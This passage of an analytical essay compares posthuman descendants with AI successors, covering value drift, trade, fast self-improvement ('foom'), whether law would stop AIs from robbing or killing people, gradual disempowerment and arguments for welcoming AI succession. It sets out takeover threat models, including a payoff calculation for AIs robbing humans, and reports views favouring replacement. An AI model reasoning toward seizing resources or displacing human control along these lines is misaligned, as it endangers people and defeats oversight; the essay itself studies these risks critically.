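- humans converge with one another, while AIs and aliens generally do not converge with them;
- a fair share of humans, AIs and aliens all converge.

Posthuman descendants and AI successors would differ in kind only if something like the middle possibility were true. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their arguments make this possibility less plausible, although many people believe it. If something in the arguments for the right moral view, or in good experiences themselves, leads minds to the same values, it should do so for AIs as well as people. If nothing does, they think shared human preferences are far too weak to lead everyone to exactly the same answer.

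Their reasoning depends on the target being tiny. If our values combine more like the square roots than like food and water, people don't need to reach exactly the same answer. In the table, two agents could disagree by a factor of two about how much a good matters and still lose only 5 per cent of the value. Shared human preferences may well keep people that close together. So the middle possibility remains quite plausible on easygoing views and implausible on fussy ones. The weakest position is to hold both that value is fragile and that all humans would agree on reflection, because it requires the most exact convergence.

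### Values that run out

Fragility would also matter less if people's wants could be fully satisfied. Much of what people want is for themselves and their families, and Carlsmith considered the hope that a rich future would satisfy these wants, leaving more impartial ones to guide people's choices. He thought this another convenient guess. He also asked why, if this works for people, AIs couldn't be given wants that can be fully satisfied too.

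Forethought's essay gives reasons to doubt that people's selfish wants will run out. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. What billionaires give away today is at best weak evidence that selfish wants will run out. They hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

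Differences in values can matter even more when only some of an agent's wants can be fully satisfied. Once all but one are satisfied, the remaining want controls nearly all the spare resources, and two agents who behave alike while poor may have quite different remaining wants. An AI that wanted a single paperclip would leave almost the whole universe to others, though it might still take many resources to make sure that nobody took its paperclip. An AI with a thousand modest wants and one unlimited want would, in the long run, act much like an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible. The important question is whether any want is unlimited, and human descent does not settle it.

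### Divided power

People have always had different values, and they mostly live together without finding out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith concluded that the alignment problem is at least partly about the balance of power, and that it would be frightening for any agent, human or artificial, to gain complete control of the future.

Dividing power among several successors does not by itself make the result good. Carlsmith imagined an ecosystem of AIs competing to make staples, thumb-tacks and paperclips. That would probably not be much better than paperclips alone, and the humans might still be dead. Those who care about something we would recognise as good need enough power to protect it, but not all the power.

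With that much power, groups with different values could gain a lot from trade. Forethought's essay describes a large group that would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a small one that wants as much happiness as possible. If the large group took the Milky Way and the small one took every other galaxy, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share resources by creating minds that are both blissful and wise. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse thought a bargain might be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and those who, like Faggella, hope for a radically different worthy successor.

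Similar values do not always lead to better bargains. Moorhouse and MacAskill noted that two people who care above all about worship but follow different gods have little to offer each other, while either could strike a good deal with an environmentalist. By the same reasoning, posthuman descendants who wanted the same planets as we do, for a slightly different way of life, could be harder to bargain with than AIs that wanted only barren asteroids. Trade does least when both sides have linear values with different exact targets. Trade also invites threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares about them, and carrying out a few such threats could cancel much of the good that trade achieves.

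Moorhouse and MacAskill still found trade among partly convergent groups more promising than general agreement. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is below 1 per cent of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10 per cent. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why, given such odds, society should aim for the narrow target instead of looking for very good futures that are easier to reach and hard to fall out of.

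Trade also requires someone to bargain for our values. People alive today could do that with AIs if they kept enough power to give the AIs a reason to trade. But they will not be there to bargain with descendants 100,000 years from now, and by then there may be no group with values like ours. Divided power can limit what our contemporaries do to one another, but it can protect our values from drift only if some group of descendants or some institution still holds them.

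## Speed of change and the fate of people alive at the time

Descendants who live 100,000 years from now can't hurt anyone alive today. AI successors who took over within a decade would share the planet with us, and could kill us, rob us or look after us. So even if both ended up with values equally far from ours, the way the change happened might still differ in kind.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, identified two fears that lead people to worry much more about future AIs than about future humans. One is that AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and take people's property. The other is that AIs are more likely to have values that would make the long-run future almost worthless. He calls preventing these outcomes the "notkilleveryone" and "good future" parts of the alignment problem.

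Successors might treat the people alive at the time well and still make the long-run future bad, or the reverse. For example, they might pay the last humans generous pensions and still fill the galaxy with paperclips. Speed matters most for the fear of violence, since successors can only kill or rob people who are alive when they take over. For someone who cares only about the long-run future, slow change is better than fast change only if it gives people a chance to change the outcome.

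### One per cent a generation

Scott Aaronson thought that the rate of change mattered most. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that people accept a change of 1 per cent in each generation, even though it eventually adds up to a very different future, but worry far more about an abrupt takeover. He compared such a takeover to an alien invasion, or to our own species meeting earlier human species, which it interbred with a little but mostly wiped out. He thought people worry partly because they have much less opportunity to influence whatever is replacing them.

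Taken literally, his figure means that a fraction 0.99^n of today's values remains after n generations. Half are gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, and about 3 per cent are lost over a seventy-year life. Hanson forecasts that growth could compress a thousand years of cultural change into a decade, even without AI. At that pace, a third of today's values would be gone in ten years, half in about seventeen, and 94 per cent in seventy. Aaronson's worry about speed would then apply to human descendants too. As discussed earlier, though, it is doubtful that growth could become so fast without machine minds.

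Slow change gives people time to influence their successors. Parents can see what their children are becoming and argue with them, reward them or set a different example. Slow change also makes correction easier. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that societies have gradually developed "cultural antibodies" against new dangers such as mass spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They worried that AI could generate and test ideas so fast that harmful ones would spread before people learned to recognise them.

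Consent is also easier to get when change is slow, partly because the people who would have hated the final result die before it arrives.

Hanson told Aaronson that AI change will be continuous too, with each new version not very different from the last. Even if that is true, people may be unable to correct the changes. If a new version appears every month and people need a year to notice that something has gone wrong, twelve versions will have appeared before anyone objects. Whether people can correct the successors depends on how much the successors change in the time their overseers take to respond, so it does not help that each step is small or that the AIs experience the process as slow.

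### One AI that outruns the world

"Foom" is the extreme case of rapid change. *Foom Update*, a 2022 post by Hanson, describes this scenario, which he argues against. A single computer system starts out weak and under its makers' control. Within days or weeks, it studies and rewrites itself until it is far more capable than all humans and other computers combined. The rewriting also changes its values in large and unpredictable ways.

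Hanson's main objection is that one project would have to innovate much faster than the rest of the world combined. For example, if a project started with one ten-thousandth of the world's ability to innovate and had to match the rest of the world in four weeks, its ability would have to double about thirteen times relative to everyone else's, or about once every two days. Hanson sees no single discovery that could do this, because he thinks intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, each of which relies on many well-made parts. Better tools for writing software would also speed up the project's competitors. He compared the project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to invent all of modern industry in his own forge.

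In 2023 he put the probability of foom at much less than 1 per cent. He argued that very sudden advances, techniques that improve almost every ability, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so all three together must be much rarer. If the three were independent and each had a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of all three would be about 0.01 per cent. But a system that became good at improving itself might well improve both suddenly and broadly, and its makers would have strong reasons to keep the method secret. If the first event had a probability of 5 per cent and each of the other two then had an even chance of following, the chance of all three would be about 1.25 per cent, a hundred times higher. Aaronson thought that even a probability of a few per cent would be more than enough reason to devote resources to the danger.

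The evidence Hanson cited in 2022 is partly out of date. He observed that the impressive AI systems of the time had done almost no self-improvement, and that the best were not far ahead of the second and third best. Models now help train their successors, but they do so at several companies and mostly under human direction. This resembles Hanson's forecast of rapid change across an entire economy at least as much as it resembles foom.

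For Hanson, foom differs from ordinary change mainly in speed and in the number of successors. He told Aaronson that it pulls closer something that would otherwise exist in the far future. He said that when he presses people on foom, many concede that they are really bothered by the AI being different from us. But the change in timing could put people alive now at the mercy of a dangerous stranger they would otherwise never have met. The number of successors also matters, because Hanson's reasons for expecting peace depend on there being many.

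### Whether law would protect the weak

Hanson challenged people who think human descendants are far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. "Ask yourself how sure you are of that," he wrote. We have some reason for confidence about descendants born into ordinary families, because a movement to kill the old would have to recruit people whose own parents would be among the victims. But this reason applies much less to a digital population or to a colony that has lived apart for centuries.

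Hanson does not rely mainly on affection. In his Quillette essay, he noted that working adults could band together today, kill the retirees and take their property. He said economists do not see altruism as the main reason this rarely happens. People fear legal punishment and social disapproval, and those who start one such revolution have reason to fear becoming victims of the next.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson quoted his 1994 essay on minds copied into computers, which asks why short people don't rise up and kill the tall. One reason is that blond people might be next. Another is that short and tall people live and work together, so the tall would hear of the plot early and retaliate or suggest a different victim. Hanson concluded that robots would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees, as long as they stay well integrated into society,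 gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect a law that also keeps the peace among robots.

The same reasoning led Robin Hanson to care more about whether successors obey the law than about what they value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, from 2009, he compared choosing future robots with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and would not study a survey of the inhabitants' values. If robots became vastly more capable than people, we would have few skills to offer them, but we could still live comfortably as long as they respected our property.

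Aaronson disagreed. He said that a Jewish person wondering in the 1930s whether to move back to Europe might have found the current laws acceptable, but would also have needed to look at the culture, because law and culture change together. In his view, if successors are powerful enough and their values are alien enough, no law will protect us. Carlsmith similarly thought Hanson was too quick to assume that legal and social incentives would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power, meaning the means of physical force.

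*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the obvious answer to when powerful AIs would benefit from breaking the law. They would take people's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, were greater than the value of anything people might produce with it. Once AIs can do every kind of work better and more cheaply, what people might produce matters little, so our safety depends on the cost of stealing.

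Guive Assadi argued in *The case for AI property rights* that this cost would be high even if violence were easy. An AI coalition that robbed people would make every AI wonder whether it might be next, and those who feared robbery would stop working and investing. Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. The other forty-nine states could change the law and take it, but they don't.

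A simple model shows how large the feared loss must be to deter AIs from robbing people. Suppose that people own a share s of all wealth and AIs own the rest, 1 − s. If AIs rob people, they gain s but lose a fraction d of their own wealth as confidence falls. Ignoring the cost of fighting, AIs lose more than they gain if d is greater than s/(1 − s).

| Share of wealth that people own | Loss of AI wealth needed to deter robbery |
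|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |

The protection is therefore weakest if AIs become able to overpower people while people still own much of the world, as might happen after a sudden change. It is stronger if people have already become a small group of pensioners whose savings are hardly worth taking. This fits Hanson's remark that such a scheme would need a large enough group of victims to be profitable.

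But the model assumes that AIs would see robbing people as a precedent for robbing one another. European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants but still trusted their own title deeds, because they saw themselves as separate from the people they dispossessed. Hanson had this danger in mind when he warned that violence is more common between separated groups, and that banishing digital minds to space or treating them as property might be especially unwise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that AIs would not unite against people, just as clever people have never united against everyone else, and that an AI planning a coup would risk exposure each time it approached another AI. In reply, another commenter suspected that the outcome would look much the same to us unless many of the AIs were aligned. People would have no such protection against a single AI that had rapidly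 improved itself far beyond all others, since it would have no other AIs to fear or reassure.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that current law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. They modelled the two sides as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a one-sided attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and mutual attack is worth 1 to each. A side then always gains one point by attacking. Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AIs the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. If trade raised the value of peace to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, though a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight.

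These rights would help only if people had something that AIs wanted to buy. Otherwise, AIs that could easily win a conflict would gain less from trade, and the danger that Carlsmith described would return. The same is true of posthuman descendants who no longer needed ordinary people. Whether successors rob us therefore depends heavily on how strong, how separate from us and how numerous they are. Origin matters mainly because children grow up in the families of the people they replace, while AIs would have to form such ties in some other way.

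### The alien fleet

In an Astral Codex Ten essay on the quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk, Scott Alexander described a thought experiment that separates violence from the worth of the successors. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander asked whether we should defeat them if some clever trick would let us, and bet that even Page would side with humanity. He did not consider this prejudice, since nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting colonists to wipe out Native Americans. He argued that the basic rights to life, liberty and property decide the matter, and said he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not involve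 force.

Suppose instead that the crew are descendants of people who left Earth 10,000 years ago. Most of us would still defend ourselves, and would not accept distant kinship as an excuse for the attack. Fear of violence therefore gives us the same reason to resist human descendants as to resist AIs that behave the same way.

Now suppose the fleet asks permission to settle on Mars, keeps every promise to us, and then turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It has violated nobody's right to life, liberty or property, but the long-run future is almost worthless. A ban on replacement by force therefore protects people alive at the time without guaranteeing good successors. Before discussing the fleet, Alexander listed other things he would want from AI successors, including consciousness, separate individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy. Someone who cared only about the long-run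 future might even side with the original fleet if its civilisation seemed likely to be better than ours.

### Replacement without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which AI replaces people slowly and peacefully, with no sudden jump in ability and no AI that seeks power. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do now partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these systems can't function without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. For example, shops sell coffee that people like because people earn money by working and spend it on coffee.

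As AIs become better and cheaper than people at one job after another, companies, states and culture depend on people less. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Culture also loses a safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out with those people, but an idea that AIs can spread doesn't need healthy people to survive. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, for instance when companies grow rich by replacing workers and use the money to influence politics. In this account, people can't simply refuse the next step, because others who accept it will take their place.

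The paper distinguishes two outcomes, neither of which requires theft. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares, public payments or a basic income, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AIs can pay more.

Hanson's essay divided the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need, and everyone else, and noted that almost everyone today belongs to the last group. In a sudden transition, most of them might starve without enough charity. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. This could prevent absolute disempowerment but would not restore people's influence. Hanson accepted that humans might no longer be at the centre of civilisation even if they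 lived comfortably. He observed that many critics find this unacceptable even if AIs earn their position under the same rules we now apply to one another.

Relative disempowerment could make the distant future worthless even if the change were slow and peaceful, everyone alive enjoyed a long and prosperous life, and every contract were honoured. Aaronson's slow change would then spare the living without giving them any lasting influence over their successors. The paper adds that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

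The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people, citizens might have time to rebuild the safeguards. The history of automation also gives some reason for doubt, since workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at almost every kind of thinking.

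Even when culture changes quickly, people ordinarily still do the work, so the economy and the state need them and have some reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. This is a better reason than speed to treat human descendants differently from AI successors, but it does not apply to every human descendant. Hanson expects that ems, which count as posthuman descendants, may remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks for a long time. An economy that ran on ems could do without ordinary people as easily as one that ran on AIs.

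## What would follow if the difference were only one of degree

Suppose Hanson is right that posthuman descendants and AI successors differ only in degree. That difference could still be large, so we can also grant him a stronger claim, that the two would end up with values about equally far from ours and be about equally dangerous to the people alive when they took over.

The premise that descendants and AI successors differ only in degree compares two futures but doesn't establish how good either one is. Both might lie at 0.2 on the scale of distance, in which case we could welcome either, or at 0.95, in which case we should dread both. Anyone who fears AIs and trusts descendants would have to change one attitude or the other, but the premise doesn't determine which. It also gives nobody a reason to prefer AI successors, because if both futures are equally dangerous, we have no reason to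 leave the course we are on.

Timing can still favour human descendants. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AIs with values at a distance of 0.6 from ours could take over in ten years, while a human lineage would need 10,000 years to drift that far. By our values, the human future is better for nearly all of those 10,000 years. That is 1 per cent of a million-year future, which may seem small to someone who cares about all times equally, but it includes nearly everything that matters to someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. A human lineage could also hand power to AIs later, whereas AIs in control might never hand it back.

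People who take the premise seriously have responded to it in four ways. Some accept both kinds of successor, some want to steer both, some prefer their own kind whatever its values, and some want to wait until people can judge better.

### Accepting a strange future

Hanson accepts that the future will be strange because he thinks preventing it would require giving up too much. In his Quillette essay, he granted that people have benefited from past change but may only have been lucky, so a civilisation that likes where it is might stop changing, or create central powers that could control change worldwide and allow only what most people approve. He thought this might be worth considering, but as a response to change in general, because he did not see AI as the fundamental problem.

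In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects much stronger global governance over the coming centuries, because human organisations have kept growing. He also expects artificial life to speed up natural selection, which would give a world government more to manage, including overpopulation, economic competition and value drift. Colonies around other stars would threaten its control, because each could change its own rules and then outcompete the home system. The government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

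One lasting failure could undo such a policy, so Hanson thinks a ban would look more attractive than supervision. If each colony had, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever escaping control, the chance that none escaped would be about 37 per cent with 1,000 colonies and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. A reader of the post doubted that even a ban would hold for ever, since people escape from North Korea.

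Hanson therefore sees a choice between a quiet civilisation, which stays small and keeps its values under control, and an expanding one, whose values nobody controls. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* reports Hanson's view that unless a technological civilisation has begun to spread, it will either destroy itself or reach a fairly quiet steady state within 10 million years or so. Hanson prefers expansion, even if the descendants would seem alien to us. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he described the belief that a coordinated world could "take control of evolution" as common in modern views of the future. He fears that people will act on that belief.

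The best argument for his choice is the size of an expanding civilisation. If each of Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion reachable galaxies has 100 billion stars, such a civilisation could use 2 × 10^21 of them. Even if a quiet civilisation made perfect use of one star and the expanding one got only a billionth as much value from each of its stars, the expanding future would be worth two trillion times as much on a linear view of value.

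The calculation fails if the expanding descendants keep nothing that we value, because multiplying zero value by 2 × 10^21 still gives zero. It also fails on views that put a low ceiling on value. And if the descendants fill space with suffering, expansion makes things worse. So besides claiming that descendants and AIs would diverge equally, Hanson needs both to keep at least a little of what we care about. He expects that they will, but this is part of his forecast and doesn't follow from the premise.

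Richard Sutton treats succession by digital minds and succession by augmented humans as versions of one event, and considers it inevitable. In an interview in September 2025, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view from which to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
- They will not stop at the human level.
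- Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Hanson's forecast of a strong world government contradicts the first of these. If he is right, people could prevent succession, and they would need another reason to allow it.

Sutton acknowledged that what is inevitable might still be bad. He welcomed the change because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and because designed intelligence would be a turning point in the history of the universe, comparable to the appearance of stars or of life. He said we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

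Patel replied that kinship settles little, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody would hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were our children. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad", Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change he would get.

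Sutton also said that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on others. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because most people have not agreed to it and, by his account, could not stop it. He might answer that the same is true of most of history, and he did remark that ordinary people have little say over nuclear weapons or nation states. But that is a complaint about how the world works, and it is hardly a reason to impose more change on people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, but one can agree with that and still not want them to replace us.

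Daniel Faggella does not accept every successor. He appears in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, part of a podcast series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve" to steer the future. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) asked him about two traits of a worthy successor and which kinds of succession to avoid. At the New York symposium that Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss we can't imagine, we should consider letting it.

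Hanson sets no such condition. As Faggella's guest, he warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order unless people change course drastically. Adaptiveness helps to predict who will win, but a paperclipper could have plenty of it. Scott Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten of what he would want from AI successors shows the difference between adaptiveness and worth. Even a paperclipper would study physics to build better machines, so an interest in physics is little evidence of a successor's worth. A paperclipper might not develop art and music so easily.

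Faggella's conditions also create a problem for him. Nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, but we don't doubt that a child born in the ordinary way is. His test could therefore favour biological descendants for a long time, even if their values were no closer to ours than an AI's. And once we require successors to pass tests, we have to influence which ones exist, and that amounts to steering.

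### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why people come to welcome replacement by AI. He argues that AI creates painful tensions, especially for the people who build it. They know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to see themselves as good people. They may grieve over becoming obsolete and dread extinction, even though recent centuries have taught them that technology makes life better. A belief that relieves all these tensions at once, by making the builder a hero on the right side of history, will tend to spread whether or not it is true.

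Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he mostly leaves aside whether it is true. A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Hanson's suggestion that fear of AI is a form of "othering" is similar. So is the claim that successionism borrows from religious ideas of salvation, which Samuel discussed with Illing on a Vox podcast.

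The origin of a view does not refute it, but Kulveit's account can reduce the weight we give to agreement. If many people at AI companies find replacement acceptable, and the belief also makes their work easier to live with, their numbers are weak evidence that they are right. One researcher told Samuel that he was content for humans to die out because the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text. His job might explain why he finds that comforting, but to show that he is wrong we would have to look at what training on human text passes on to AIs.

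### Steering descendants as well as AIs

Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Hanson's premise. If human values would drift, even without AI, until future people were paperclippers relative to us, anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to exert more control over it. The problem of making AIs pursue a good future would then extend to our descendants.

He thinks this need not mean fixing today's opinions in place, since people could leave room for any moral progress they would endorse on reflection. It need not mean brainwashing anyone either. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who lives by strict moral rules. Nobody has altered Sally's mind, because she never existed.

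Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong question, at least to begin with. Almost anyone who comes into existence with certain values is glad that the process did not produce someone with different ones. If we accidentally set off a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered, but that would be no evidence about whether we should have.

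The better question, he argues, is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. A traditional reason to think they would be is that if we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree. If he had somehow prevented its abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. He seems to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith observes that this would tend to produce futures that would horrify us even after reflection. If the Greeks would approve of us, they gave up little through their restraint, and the case is poor evidence that drift leads anywhere terrible. If they would not, they gave up something they cared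 about, and we should hesitate to follow their example.

Hanson might reply that an impartial judge would count our gain as well as the Greeks' loss. We exist, and most of us value our lives and freedoms. But a judge who counts whatever successors happen to value must also count the satisfaction of the beings who maximise suffering. To exclude it, the judge needs a standard for the worth of values, and could then use that standard to favour some futures over others.

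Even after granting that uncontrolled human values would end up horrifying or meaningless to us, Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and he credits Hanson with noticing something real. He thinks that work on AI alignment should prompt the same unease, and in one respect more. Developers training an AI alter a system that already exists, which doesn't look like choosing which mind to create from scratch, so he thinks the worry about brainwashing is more serious there than in the case of the boulder.

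Patel suggested a milder kind of steering to Sutton. Good parents, he said, try to raise children who are honest and will refuse to take part in something harmful, but they don't plan for a son to become president. He thought this might be a reasonable aim for AIs too. Sutton asked whether there are universal values everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this has never stopped people from giving their children a good education.

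The main objection to steering is that it requires power that someone could abuse or lose. Holding a lineage near our values for 100,000 years would take institutions that last longer than any government has, and the values of the people running them would drift too. Success might look like Hanson's quiet civilisation. The objection is weaker for the next few decades, when AIs are much easier to influence than posthuman descendants. Developers are choosing how to train AIs now, while almost nothing we do today will reliably shape what people want in the year 100,000. Someone who thinks both would diverge equally can therefore still put most of their effort into AIs, where it is more likely to work.

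### Preferring one's own kind

A person could also grant that the two kinds of successor would have equally foreign values and still prefer human descendants. The essay that imagined chimps giving way to clever, kindly llamas defends this view. Its author prefers relatives to strangers with similar traits, would not let anyone kill or sterilise those relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and feels the same way about humanity. The essay admits that a definition of value that requires human bodies would be hard to justify, but argues that people can care about their own kind without one.

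Samuel gave a related reason in her Vox report, writing that value is "always value to someone". On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether AIs would be more valuable than humans from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't value anything. Faggella's comparison of humanity to a torch assumes a judge who cares only about the flame.

Hanson's premise does not damage this response, since the preference never depended on a difference in values. It may even help. Suppose that someone gives the worth of a human future k times the weight of an equally good AI future, with k greater than 1. They will choose human descendants whenever

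k × (worth of the human future) > worth of the AI future.

Suppose we multiply the value of a future with posthuman descendants by k because we prefer them to AI successors. If the two futures are equally good, any k above 1 is enough to favor the descendants. If the AI future would be fifty times better, k would have to exceed 50, and few people would defend a preference that strong in public policy.

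Critics say that an inborn preference is not necessarily a justified one. A commenter on the essay reported an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another replied that such urges sabotage our other aims, while a love of our own kind need not. Carlsmith points out that we always draw ethical lines somewhere, since we think it fine to eat apples but not babies, and to own a laptop but not a slave. Drawing the line at human descent is therefore not unusual, but anyone who does so has to explain why descent matters in the way that the difference between a slave and a laptop does. Racists have also appealed to kinship, and Hanson would add that machines may carry more of our culture than some of our relatives do.

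It is also unclear how far "one's own kind" extends. The essay accepts very gradual improvement if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. Its author would probably agree to become their own remote descendant, gene by gene, if they could reflect on each step. So the essay could approve of a lineage that ended up with thoroughly alien values, yet reject an AI with the same values. Someone who cares about family ties for their own sake can accept that result, but someone who cares about them because they tend to preserve what the family loves can't. Samuel saw part of this difficulty. She thought that appeals to fixed human traits, such as Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human", were an insufficient guide because humans have always been changing, as when farming changed the shape of our jaws.

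### Waiting until people can judge

Kulveit ended his essay by arguing for putting off the decision to hand over to successors. Some future version of humanity may want to do it, he wrote, but individual people could still become much smarter and wiser, and humanity could become much better at deciding things together. He would improve both first. A handover that such a humanity chose after reflection would be very different from one that competition forced on us. A commenter in an online discussion of Hanson's views argued similarly that people might learn to judge which directions of value drift are good before they allow much drift, and that it would be worth taking more than ten years out of a billion to try.

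Measured in time alone, waiting is cheap. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years uses up a millionth of that. Hanson's worry is that the delay would never end, because only a very strong authority could make the whole world wait, and such an authority might not want to let go. Let p be the chance of a good future if people go ahead now, w the chance if they wait and the waiting ends, and q the chance that it never ends. If a civilisation that waits for ever counts as a failure, waiting is better when

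w × (1 − q) > p.

The table shows how much waiting has to improve the odds if going ahead now gives an even chance of a good future.

| Chance that the delay never ends | Chance of a good future that waiting has to offer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 100% |

Even a slight gain in wisdom is enough to justify delay if the risk of the delay becoming permanent is small, but people would have to learn a great deal if that risk were one in five. The table understates the value of waiting if a quiet civilisation in one solar system would be nearly as good as a vast one. Hanson and Kulveit could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about delay if they value a small, happy civilisation differently.

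In a June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog also favored waiting, but until AIs are wise enough to decide instead of people. Before AIs are given most high-stakes decisions, there should be strong evidence that they are not scheming, and they should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be willing to change their values for good reasons. They should also have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company. The AIs would then find and follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise work out a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection.

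The proposal relies on a premise much like Hanson's. The essay argues that over long periods our values either stay roughly the same or drift. Keeping them the same would require a lock-in as frightening as the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If they drift, they will become alien whether or not AIs are in charge, so alien values are not a special objection to AIs that reflect. The author guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a future nobody guided would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

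This argument leaves out slow drift that people examine and approve as it happens, which is what supporters of delay want. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would do this well, because they rarely think hard about ethics and often ignore their own conclusions. That describes people fairly so far, but if they are careless about morality, they are also likely to be careless about deciding which AIs have become wise.

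That decision would be hard because, as Kulveit warns, people can confuse progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some versions of ChatGPT have already led users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, without having made any notable advance in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but such a survey would also reward an AI that was merely better at convincing philosophers. Requiring several companies' AIs to agree, which the essay proposes as a guard against power grabs, might expose an AI that was promoting its maker's interests, though it would be less likely to catch a mistake they had all learned from similar training text.

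Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal to reassure people who would dislike the AIs' conclusions. Much like in Forethought's division of the galaxies, humans would control the solar system and AIs would control the rest of space. Human values in the solar system could then change at whatever pace the people there approved. But the AIs would hold almost all the resources in the universe, and the humans could not enforce the deal if the AIs' reflections led them to break it.
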